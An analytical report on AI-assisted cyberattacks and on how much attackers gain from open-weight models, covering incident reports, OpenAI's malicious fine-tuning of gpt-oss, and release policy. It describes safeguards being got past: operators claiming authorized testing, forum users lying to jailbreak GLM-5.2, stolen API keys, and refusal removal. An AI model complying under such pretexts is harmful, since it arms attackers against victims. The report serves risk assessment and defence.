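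The attack used an open-source harness, which the attacker built from two freely available programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Neither program is a model. Many accounts call the attack itself open-source, but none of them names the model or models behind its agents. TechRadar reports that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", but SecureWorld describes up to eight agents working at once, which a single model can run.

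According to SecureWorld, the models at first refused to carry out parts of the attack, and the operators overcame this by presenting the work as authorized security testing. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would probably have complied immediately. This one clue suggests that the operators used either closed models or open ones as released, and needed only a false explanation to get past their safeguards.

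The rest of the evidence is also incomplete. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that attackers had combined manual work with AI agents, and mentioned OpenClaw. But Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* reports that the ministry did not say where the attack came from and Dream did not name a group. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that the suspected link to China rests only on Dream's analysis. Outside investigators would need to see the recovered files to determine which model the attacker used, and perhaps who the attacker was.

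In a similar but separate case, the model is known. In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a Chinese-speaking operator who had connected the Hermes harness to a DeepSeek model. The model wrote code, assessed vulnerabilities and helped choose targets. Hermes included a ready-made tool for jailbreaking models, which suggests that the DeepSeek model still had its refusals in place. The operator could have used either DeepSeek's published weights or the online access it sells.

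DeepSeek may have contributed little to the operator's successes. Tenable says that the AI agents scanned for vulnerable systems, but that the operator carried out the confirmed break-ins manually. These included stealing data from three targets and gaining the ability to run commands on 11 others.

### Campaigns that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most capable attackers in any of these sources. It covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a Chinese-speaking team that targeted about 50 organizations and included two undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets.

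All of these hackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. The attackers could therefore get access to good closed models, but apparently not the best ones.

Attackers often used these models without paying for them. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill a customer's account. ShinyHunters affiliates who found such keys in a victim's systems switched to using them for their own attacks, and used one for about three weeks. A thief with a working key can use a large, capable model without any hardware to run it. Training a small open-weight model for hacking would take a lot of work and might well produce a worse result.

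Anthropic reports that at least two of the attackers used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. These are harnesses rather than models, and they organize a model's work through the stages of a break-in. Their use fits the results of hands-on tests, where a better harness sometimes helped more than extra training did. Estimates of what attackers can build should therefore include public harnesses as well as public models.

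The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched systems. AI mainly let a few people work faster and attack more targets at once. A general-purpose model that handles long tasks well is probably better suited to this than a small model with more security knowledge.

The report also briefly mentions other models. A platform serving biologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for electronic warfare and connected that software to a separate model, which the researcher ran on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name either model or say whether anyone had trained it further. The second case is the only one in the report where an actor clearly ran a model privately, and Anthropic learned of it only because the researcher was also using Claude.

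None of the report's five biology cases clearly involves a publicly released biology version of an open model either. In one, a researcher used Claude to build a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines. The system may have included a sequence model. Anthropic says it doesn't claim that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm, so the cases are at most evidence of what a capable laboratory might use if it intended harm.

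### Why private models are hard to see

Anthropic can study misuse of Claude because the requests pass through its systems. One Anthropic analysis of attackers' methods draws on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. All of them had used Claude, so the analysis doesn't measure how many attackers preferred something else. Attackers who run an open-weight model privately leave no such records with a provider.

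This difference could distort the picture enormously. Suppose that 500 attackers use closed models and 500 run open models privately, and that investigators identify the model in 40% of the closed cases but only 2% of the private ones. They would identify 200 closed models and 10 open ones:

$$\frac{200}{200 + 10} \approx 95\%$$

Closed models would make up 95% of the known cases but only half of all cases. The two detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, so we can't use the known cases to estimate how attackers divide between open and closed models.

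Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Fortune (2026) reported that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company knew a great deal about what the AI agent had done but not which language model was behind it. Axios later linked the breach to OpenAI's models. If one of the best-informed companies in the field couldn't identify a model from the traces it left, an ordinary victim would probably be unable to tell a security derivative from its base model.

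The best views of attackers' own systems have come from their mistakes. Unit 42 found the DeepSeek operator, who had left a copy of Hermes exposed on the internet, because of that exposure, which also included scripts, target lists and records of past sessions. Researchers could look for more such cases by scanning the internet for self-hosted models that outsiders can reach. Such a scan could also show which models people run and how common security derivatives are.

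Most people who run their own models are not attackers, and a model's name doesn't show what its owner does with it. A careful attacker would also keep the server closed or give the model an uninformative name. Scans would therefore be better for measuring how popular security derivatives are than for finding the ones used for crime.

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release in June 2026, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it for hacking, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some said they only had to claim they were protecting their own company. If a simple lie works, attackers have little need for a version with its refusals removed. Baker also said that much of the AI-made malware seen in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill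 to use AI on a large scale. Forum talk is weaker evidence than an actual attack, but it suggests that criminals take an interest in new general-purpose models soon after release.

Publishers of threat reports also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found and are not typical. Dream and Tenable sell security products, and Tenable's account of the Taiwan attack advises readers on which of them to use. Dramatic attacks by AI agents are therefore likely to get more attention than a criminal's use of a small model to sort stolen files.

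Nearly all of these cases also happened before attackers could download GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai planned to release at the end of August 2026. Until then, a stolen Claude key often gave an attacker a better hacking model than anything available to download. GLM-5.3 makes that advantage much smaller because it comes close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Attackers who switched to it and ran it privately would disappear from Anthropic's reports, even if they did more damage than before.

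## What evaluators build when they tune a model for harm

Incident reports rarely show what a skilled attacker could build in private, so some evaluators build it themselves. They train a model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks and then test it, a method called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues published the results on August 5, 2025.

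OpenAI wanted to know whether a tuned gpt-oss could reach "High" capability, a level defined in its safety policy. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that the tuned model could not reach that level. It also examined whether the release would give attackers much that other open-weight models didn't already offer, and concluded that it would add at most a little in biology.

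### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who knows machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can gather training data in the relevant field and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. OpenAI played the attacker using the training system behind its own reasoning models. That system is probably better than anything a criminal group has.

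OpenAI doesn't say in the paper how much it actually spent, and it postpones cost estimates in the gpt-oss model card. It reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker with the study's budget might therefore be able to afford the computing for a model like gpt-oss, and would mainly lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

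### The biology model

OpenAI gave the biology model a web browser and trained it by reinforcement learning on public and in-house biology data. It also trained the model to stop refusing requests. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI added training on that skill.

OpenAI then ran four tests and compared the tuned model with human experts and with a version of its reasoning model o3 that didn't refuse.

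| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss against experts | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge | multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two | one point above |
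| ProtocolQA | fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below |

Tuning produced the clearest gain on the long-form questions, which the released gpt-oss refused to answer. The tuned model scored higher than the experts, who got 20%, but a model graded the answers against detailed scoring guides, and this method may favour long answers over an expert's shorter ones. The tuned model still scored below experts on the two protocol tests despite the extra training, and those tests are closer to what a novice in a laboratory would need.

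OpenAI's paper and model card rank the models differently on the tacit knowledge test. In the paper, the tuned model scores one point higher than o3, a difference that means little, while in the model card o3 has the highest score. The paper's figures come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues warn that they aren't exactly comparable with those in the card.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more written tests. According to Wallace and colleagues, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and questioned it by hand, and on the whole found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

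The comparison with other open models is hard to interpret. The tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and not clearly better or worse than DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on the long-form questions. It was significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so was gpt-oss before tuning. OpenAI didn't tune the other models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This strengthens its case for releasing gpt-oss, but the study doesn't show how dangerous a tuned Kimi K2 would have been.

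The answer also depended on when other models were released. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and their release convinced OpenAI that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues recognize that this kind of reasoning is risky, because successive releases could each add only a little to what is already available and together reach a dangerous level.

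### The security model

For the security version, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, gave it a terminal and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

The tuned model improved slightly on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without help, so those tests couldn't show whether tuning made any difference.

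Wallace and colleagues say most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general agent work, and training on 264 more challenges did little to correct these problems.

PrivEsc-LLM gained more than 50 points, but the Vienna team started with a much smaller model than gpt-oss and trained it for only one stage of an attack. OpenAI's professional challenges covered several fields and were harder than those in the training set. The type of starting model may matter too. Levi and colleagues, who built IBM's CyberPal models, found that base models tended to learn more from security training than models that, like gpt-oss, had already been post-trained.

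Reinforcement learning could still make a model much better at hacking, despite OpenAI's small gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was fairly small and patchy, with good coverage of cryptography but no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Their harness was also simple. Z.ai later gained 30 points on ExploitBench between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, using a much broader training programme.

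### What refusal removal, browsing and training each added

The paper doesn't give a separate number for every ingredient, but it says enough for a rough breakdown.

| Ingredient | Biology | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | a large effect on the long-form questions | none, because gpt-oss already attempted every task |
| Web browsing | together with refusal removal, most of the gain | very little |
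| Reinforcement learning in the field | some gain, but not enough to match experts on protocols | a slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not tried | no improvement |
| Extra attempts or votes | no improvement from majority voting | little from choosing among possible next steps, more from hundreds of full attempts |

Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and using the browser, and OpenAI had already trained the released gpt-oss to browse. An attacker with an uncensored copy and a search tool might therefore get much of the benefit without biology training. In security, the tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

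The security scores already allow for repeated attempts, since OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. To estimate what more tries would add, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

$$\text{success within } k \text{ attempts} = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)\%$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is below 1 when a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. If *p* is 1% and the attempts are independent (α = 1), the model needs 138 of them for a 75% chance of at least one success. With α at about 0.83, it needs roughly 367, the number Wallace and colleagues estimate for the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not against a live network.

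OpenAI reports that removing refusals didn't reduce the model's general ability. But *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* finds that many existing models with their refusals removed are also sycophantic and hard to steer. Some may keep complying with harmful requests even after a user tells them not to. A science test like GPQA wouldn't reveal these problems, but they might be a nuisance to an attacker who needs an agent to follow orders exactly.

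OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To test whether this mattered, it removed the refusals from o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models scored about the same on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But the models differ in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison of matched protein models trained with and without viral data. Wallace and colleagues also list as a limitation that restoring the filtered documents might help.

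### What the reviewers criticized

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the AI evaluator METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, but METR's own table shows eight. The changes were useful. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, added the practice on protocol errors, and separated refusals from genuine failures.

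METR's main remaining criticism is that OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which it would rate a model High. OpenAI first replied that the decision is "holistic", and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they are or how it chose them. Readers therefore know that the tuned gpt-oss scored below experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether matching them would have stopped the release. This gap is serious because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using at the time. The decision may therefore have depended largely on ProtocolQA, which has only 108 questions.

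OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted more elaborate harnesses in all the tests, but OpenAI expected little benefit from rerunning everything. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI reasonably kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.

The third was to measure how much an open model would help someone who used a closed model for most of the work and switched to the open one whenever the closed one refused. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions. Outside these tests, users do combine models this way, as the platform for biologists in Anthropic's misuse report did. A tuned model could be useful for a few refused requests even if it scored lower than o3 on every test.

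In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and the first results it saw were for a tuned o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and submitted its account to OpenAI for approval before publication. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

METR also notes that OpenAI's threat model leaves out attackers who build on someone else's retrained version of gpt-oss. If a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and released the weights, an attacker could begin with that version and save much of the cost.

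### Tuning studies of other models

The comparison with o3 soon became outdated. In biology, o3 wasn't OpenAI's strongest model when the study came out, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. In security, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A tuned model close to o3 in August would have been far behind OpenAI's best model three months later.

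Biology scores have risen as well. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scores about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which human experts average 22%. SecureBio tested gpt-oss only on the questions without images, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable.

Other evaluators have also tuned open models, though not the newest ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The difference in dangerous capability between the original and modified versions grew with model size. This makes sense, since larger models usually have more knowledge that they would otherwise refuse to share, and it suggests that removing refusals from a model as big as GLM-5.3 could matter more than it did for small ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities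 by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that further training made open models from 2024 more useful for harmful tasks.

Neither study includes a model released in 2026. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, but their tests don't show how much better at hacking someone could make the model. The gpt-oss results can't show this either, because GLM-5.3 starts from a much higher level and may not make the same recurring mistakes as an agent.

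Developers of open models have often tested only the version they release. According to Wallace and colleagues, for example, Google and Meta estimated harm by measuring how often Gemma and Llama 3 refused unsafe requests. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's model card unique and says the usual response to the challenges of open models has been to ignore them. Casper and colleagues describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

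OpenAI has softened its description of how the study affected its decision. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, they say only that the results led them to believe the new harm from the release is limited.

### Evaluators and public builders compared

OpenAI had far more resources than most people who publish security models. The table compares its study with a university project and a hobbyist's model.

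| | OpenAI's tuned gpt-oss | PrivEsc-LLM | *pentest-llm* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | estimate the worst case before a release | train a small local agent for one stage of an attack | personal research on penetration testing |
| Staff | five named authors, with help from colleagues | a university team | one person |
| Data | 264 hacking challenges; public and in-house biology data | randomly generated practice machines | 2,804 examples, more than half from one public catalogue |
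| Computing | seven-figure budget assumed; actual cost not published | about $269 for the first version | under 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | yes, after supervised fine-tuning | no |
| Tools | terminal and web browser | commands on a simulated machine | none; it answers with text |
| Tests | eight biology tests, professional hacking challenges, five simulated networks | 12 scenarios, ten attempts each | ten short tasks |
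| Failures reported | yes, including methods that didn't help | yes, including the withheld weakness | none for the tuned model, which passed every task |

The assumed budget is at least 3,700 times what the Vienna team spent on its first version, yet the Vienna model improved far more over its base model. Spending evidently does not predict the size of a gain well when the base models and tests are so different.

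The most useful difference is probably that OpenAI reported what didn't work. Its account shows that several obvious methods each added less than four points on hacking challenges, while a typical model card shows only that one attempt seems to have worked. A builder with a product to promote has little reason to publish a failed training run, and Levi and colleagues complain that releases without a paper often omit even the source of the training data.

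OpenAI also had a reason to want low scores, since high ones might have delayed the release. Its use of outside reviewers makes a deliberately weak effort less likely, but the reviewers couldn't repeat the training. Developers who publish security or biology versions of open models usually want high scores.

### A public derivative of gpt-oss

The best check on OpenAI's estimate would be a public derivative of gpt-oss that someone else had trained and tested. If outsiders improved the model much more than OpenAI did, OpenAI's worst-case estimate was too low.

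IBM has released one such derivative. The largest version of CyberPal 2.0 is a fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. IBM also used the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to expand and rewrite the training examples. An attacker could use an open model to prepare training examples in the same way, and no company would be able to see the requests.

This version gained 7.5 to 12.2 points on IBM's written tests. Levi and colleagues also report that it beat OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the underlying types of weakness. IBM appears to have done much better with supervised fine-tuning than OpenAI, which got no improvement from it.

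But the two teams used none of the same tests. IBM mainly used written tests of security knowledge and analysis, while OpenAI used hacking challenges and simulated networks. Gains on the first kind may not carry over to the second. The teams also tuned different models. OpenAI worked only with gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller model may have had more room to improve.

Cybench would be the simplest shared test for security because it is public and other builders have already used it. OpenAI left it out of the main results and used it to decide when to stop training, so the tuned model's score would be slightly inflated. If OpenAI published Cybench scores for gpt-oss-120b before and after tuning, a builder could test a derivative of the same model under the same conditions and compare the gains. CyberPal would still need to be compared separately with gpt-oss-20b.

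A biology comparison would be harder to arrange. OpenAI trained its model on questions from several public biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't test it fairly. The questions on tacit knowledge are unpublished, so an outside builder can't run them. But SecureBio has already tested OpenAI's tuned model on its own questions, and could give the same ones to any public biology derivative of gpt-oss-120b without releasing the questions or the tuned model.

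## How far public models bound what an attacker could build

Public models are much better evidence of the least that attackers can build than of the most, because a more capable model might exist on a private server. A single public derivative of gpt-oss-120b that exceeded OpenAI's worst-case estimate would show that the estimate was too low, but the estimate could still be too low even if every public derivative fell short of it.

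### Why a public derivative sets a floor

A working derivative sets a lower bound on what attackers could build, because another group with the same skills, data and computing could start with the same publicly available model and do about as well. For example, PrivEsc-LLM was cheap to train, so money would not stop a group with the Vienna team's expertise from making a similar model.

If the builders also publish the weights, attackers no longer need the builders' expertise, only a computer that can run the model. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, so attackers will still have a model at least this capable, although defenders may fix the weaknesses it exploits.

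A bad test can overstate the floor, as the ten-task test of *pentest-llm* probably did. Even a well-designed test sets a floor only for the tasks it includes. For example, the November version of PrivEsc-LLM mostly failed on the one kind of weakness it had not been trained on.

The builders may also be far more skilled than most criminals, as the scientists who designed phages with Evo were.

### Why it sets no ceiling

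The best public score would be an upper limit on what attackers could build only if capable groups tried to build the most harmful model they could and then published it, and few have a reason to do both. A criminal group with an unusually good model would keep it private, and even legitimate companies hold back their strongest versions, as Cisco did with Antares.

Most people who build public models aren't trying to cause harm. Biomni-R0's scores, for instance, don't measure how capable the model would have been if the same team had trained it for dangerous laboratory work.

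Builders rarely publish failed attempts. If fifty competent teams had tried and failed to train a small model to carry out a whole network attack, that would be good evidence of a limit. Without records of failures, outsiders can't tell whether everyone failed at a task or nobody tried it. OpenAI did report its failures with gpt-oss, but they show only the limits of its own methods and data on one model in 2025.

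### What it means to find no strong derivative

Someone might argue that if attackers could build a strong hacking model from an open one, legitimate teams could too, and one of them would have published it by now. The strength of this argument depends on how often such models become public.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers can build a strong derivative and, if they can, a 30% chance that someone will have published one. (These numbers are invented.) In 1,000 such situations, attackers could build a strong derivative in 500, and one would be public in 150 of those. That leaves 850 situations with no public strong derivative, including 350 in which attackers could build one. An analyst who finds no strong derivative should therefore lower the estimate from 50% to 350 out of 850, or about 41%.

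If *p* is the starting estimate and *v* is the chance that a strong derivative would become public, the new estimate is:

$$P(\text{attackers can build it} \mid \text{none seen}) = \frac{p(1-v)}{p(1-v) + (1-p)}$$

| Chance that a strong derivative would become public | Estimate after finding none, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

Finding nothing could therefore be almost uninformative or close to decisive. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An analyst who started at 80% and expected 30% of strong derivatives to become public would still be at 74% after finding none.

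The right value of *v* differs greatly by type of model. It is very high for models with their refusals removed. Several developers published such versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, according to Blanco's article *GLM-5.3*. *v* is probably lower for models with much better hacking skills, because companies may prefer to sell them. It must be close to zero for a model trained to help with biological weapons.

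Few model cards include a reliable hands-on score, so a very capable derivative could also be on Hugging Face already without anyone having tested it properly or recognized its strength.

### Lambert's argument from the scarcity of attacks

A similar argument starts from attacks instead of models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reprints and reconsiders an argument from his newsletter in early October. He had written that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that made people fear Claude Mythos, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He also thought that people who feared open models had made a testable prediction that was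 on course to be proved wrong.

Blanco objects that an attack can happen without anyone attributing it to a particular model, so the absence of public evidence is not evidence of absence. That is a little too strong, because the absence of public evidence does count when people would probably have noticed an attack. Lambert's argument works well for disasters such as attackers shutting down a country's power grid, which people would have noticed even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. It works badly for a quiet theft of company files, which the victim may not discover for months.

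A month is also a short time. If serious misuse has a 90% chance of coming to light within a year, at a steady rate, it has only about a 17% chance of coming to light in the first month. A month without any sign of it should therefore lower a 50% estimate that such misuse is happening to about 45%. According to Blanco, Lambert said in the original post that the true answer would take years.

Within weeks there was a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October". The most serious was a flaw in PHP, software that runs many websites, that let an attacker take over the computer behind an unpatched site. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the people who found it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. They had planned to release a fix before announcing the flaw. The episode is good evidence that AI has made serious flaws easier to find, but it isn't direct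 evidence of what attackers can do with open models.

On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies must change how they handle software. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted instability but not catastrophe.

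Lambert still thinks that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. His example is the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, which works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. But criminals already have plenty of practice at luring people to websites. If they have lacked working browser exploits, a model that supplies one removes the hardest step.

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion in September, judging that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, though defenders can benefit from the model too. In one of their tests, which Blanco describes, an expert spent less than an hour supervising GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. The test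 shows that an expert using GLM-5.3 can build an attack at least this advanced, but not that someone unable to guide the model could. Lambert and Fasano's team may both be right, since attackers can have a new capability for some time before they do much damage with it.

### Saxe on private use

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe argues that privacy matters more to attackers than having the best model. Attackers who used closed models had to get around account bans and refusals, and the provider kept records that could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed it, because an attacker could run a capable agent on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse. The only further training he mentions for hacking is a "trivial" step to make the model agree to any request.

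If Saxe is right, counting public security derivatives misses most of the danger, because an attacker might never need one.

Attackers may not have moved to private models in large numbers. Anthropic was still finding capable attackers on Claude up to August, although it couldn't have seen any who had left. A commenter on Saxe's post was surprised that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models, which the commenter considered already very powerful. As possible reasons, the commenter suggested that such large models are hard to set up and that hosting services might monitor their customers.

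Saxe expects criminals to solve the first problem by selling each other access to open models. Some companies already offer something similar openly. The episode notes for *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) link to two services that provide online access to models with their refusals removed. An attacker who used one would avoid the cost of hardware but would again have to trust someone else not to keep records.

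Saxe argues that defenders have fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers have exploited new ones, and concludes that defenders should get the best AI sooner, even if attackers sometimes get it too. The case for giving trusted defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, depends on how long attackers must wait for an open model of similar ability, and they waited less than five months for GLM-5.3.

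### Woodward and Weidmann on uncensored models

Security expert Alan Woodward distinguished between removing a model's refusals oneself and offering the result to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that a site that offers such models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Anthropic's researchers needed about $4,400 of computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals on their first attempt, according to Blanco. An organized criminal group could afford that, but many individuals lack the money or the skill, and a free download removes the need for either. Distribution therefore gives more people access to this capability without raising the lower bound on what an attacker could build.

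Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them just turns a model into "an answering machine" and doesn't mean anyone will use it for harm. There are legitimate uses, such as QuaduxIT's security work.

However, Weidmann's description understates what the newest models can do. With its refusals removed, GLM-5.3 in a harness can write an exploit, run it and try again after a failure, as well as answer questions. Some uploaders also leave little doubt about the intended use. One team says it tested its GLM-5.3 derivative by having it write working ransomware.

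Weidmann is right that removing refusals doesn't make a model's owner malicious, but Woodward's concern applies even if most owners mean no harm. If one download in 10,000 went to a capable criminal, 100,000 downloads would reach ten. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make refusal removal possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

### Using the evidence in a release decision

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has no derivatives of that model to study yet, but it can study derivatives of similar models. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), recommends gathering evidence from such "proxy models", including how often people misuse them.

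Suppose a new model scores 40 on a hands-on hacking test, and its developer has decided not to release anything that attackers could raise to 60. If the best well-tested derivative of a similar model gained 15 points, the developer should assume that attackers can reach at least 55. That leaves a margin of 5 points for private builders with better data, larger budgets or a better harness. Changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points, so this margin is probably too small. The institute's draft suggests leaving a "margin of safety" for what attackers may learn after release, and a larger one when the risk is more severe or less certain.

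Gains don't always carry over from one base model to another, as the two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 showed. The developer should therefore also tune its own model for harm before release, as OpenAI did, and use public derivatives as a check on that work. If outsiders gained 15 points with a similar model and the developer's own team gains only 3, the team may not have tried hard enough.

Delaying the release of a model's weights doesn't show what outsiders could build with them. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it promised the weights by November 4, about two weeks later. A delay like this lets a developer watch how people use the model online, but outsiders can't train their own copies until they have the weights. There is no direct evidence about those copies until the developer can no longer reverse the release.

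### Whether developers have to track derivatives

The US draft recommends that developers monitor sites that host models, and ask those sites to watch for misuse and share what they find. For downloadable models, it suggests working with the sites to deal with versions "intended to increase misuse". These recommendations are voluntary, and they concern signs of misuse more than gains in skill. The draft also covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes PrivEsc-LLM and most of the hobbyists' models. The institute notes, however, that small specialized models can be misused too.

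The European Union comes closer to a requirement because its AI Act places obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing those obligations on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers that sign the relevant part of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit to gathering information about a model's capabilities and effects after release. The suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for "patterns of use". A developer could reasonably read this as a reason to follow derivatives on Hugging Face, but the measure doesn't explicitly require developers to test them.

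Another part of the Code could make it more important to track derivatives. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report. For example, a developer could justify a release by assuming that outsiders could raise the model's score by no more than 5 points, and name a larger gain as such a condition. It would then have to reassess the risk if a public derivative gained 20 points.

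In one place, the Code even treats open models as a floor on what attackers can already get. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already available to download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

The Code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can only stop distributing its own copy, warn defenders and be more careful with the next release.
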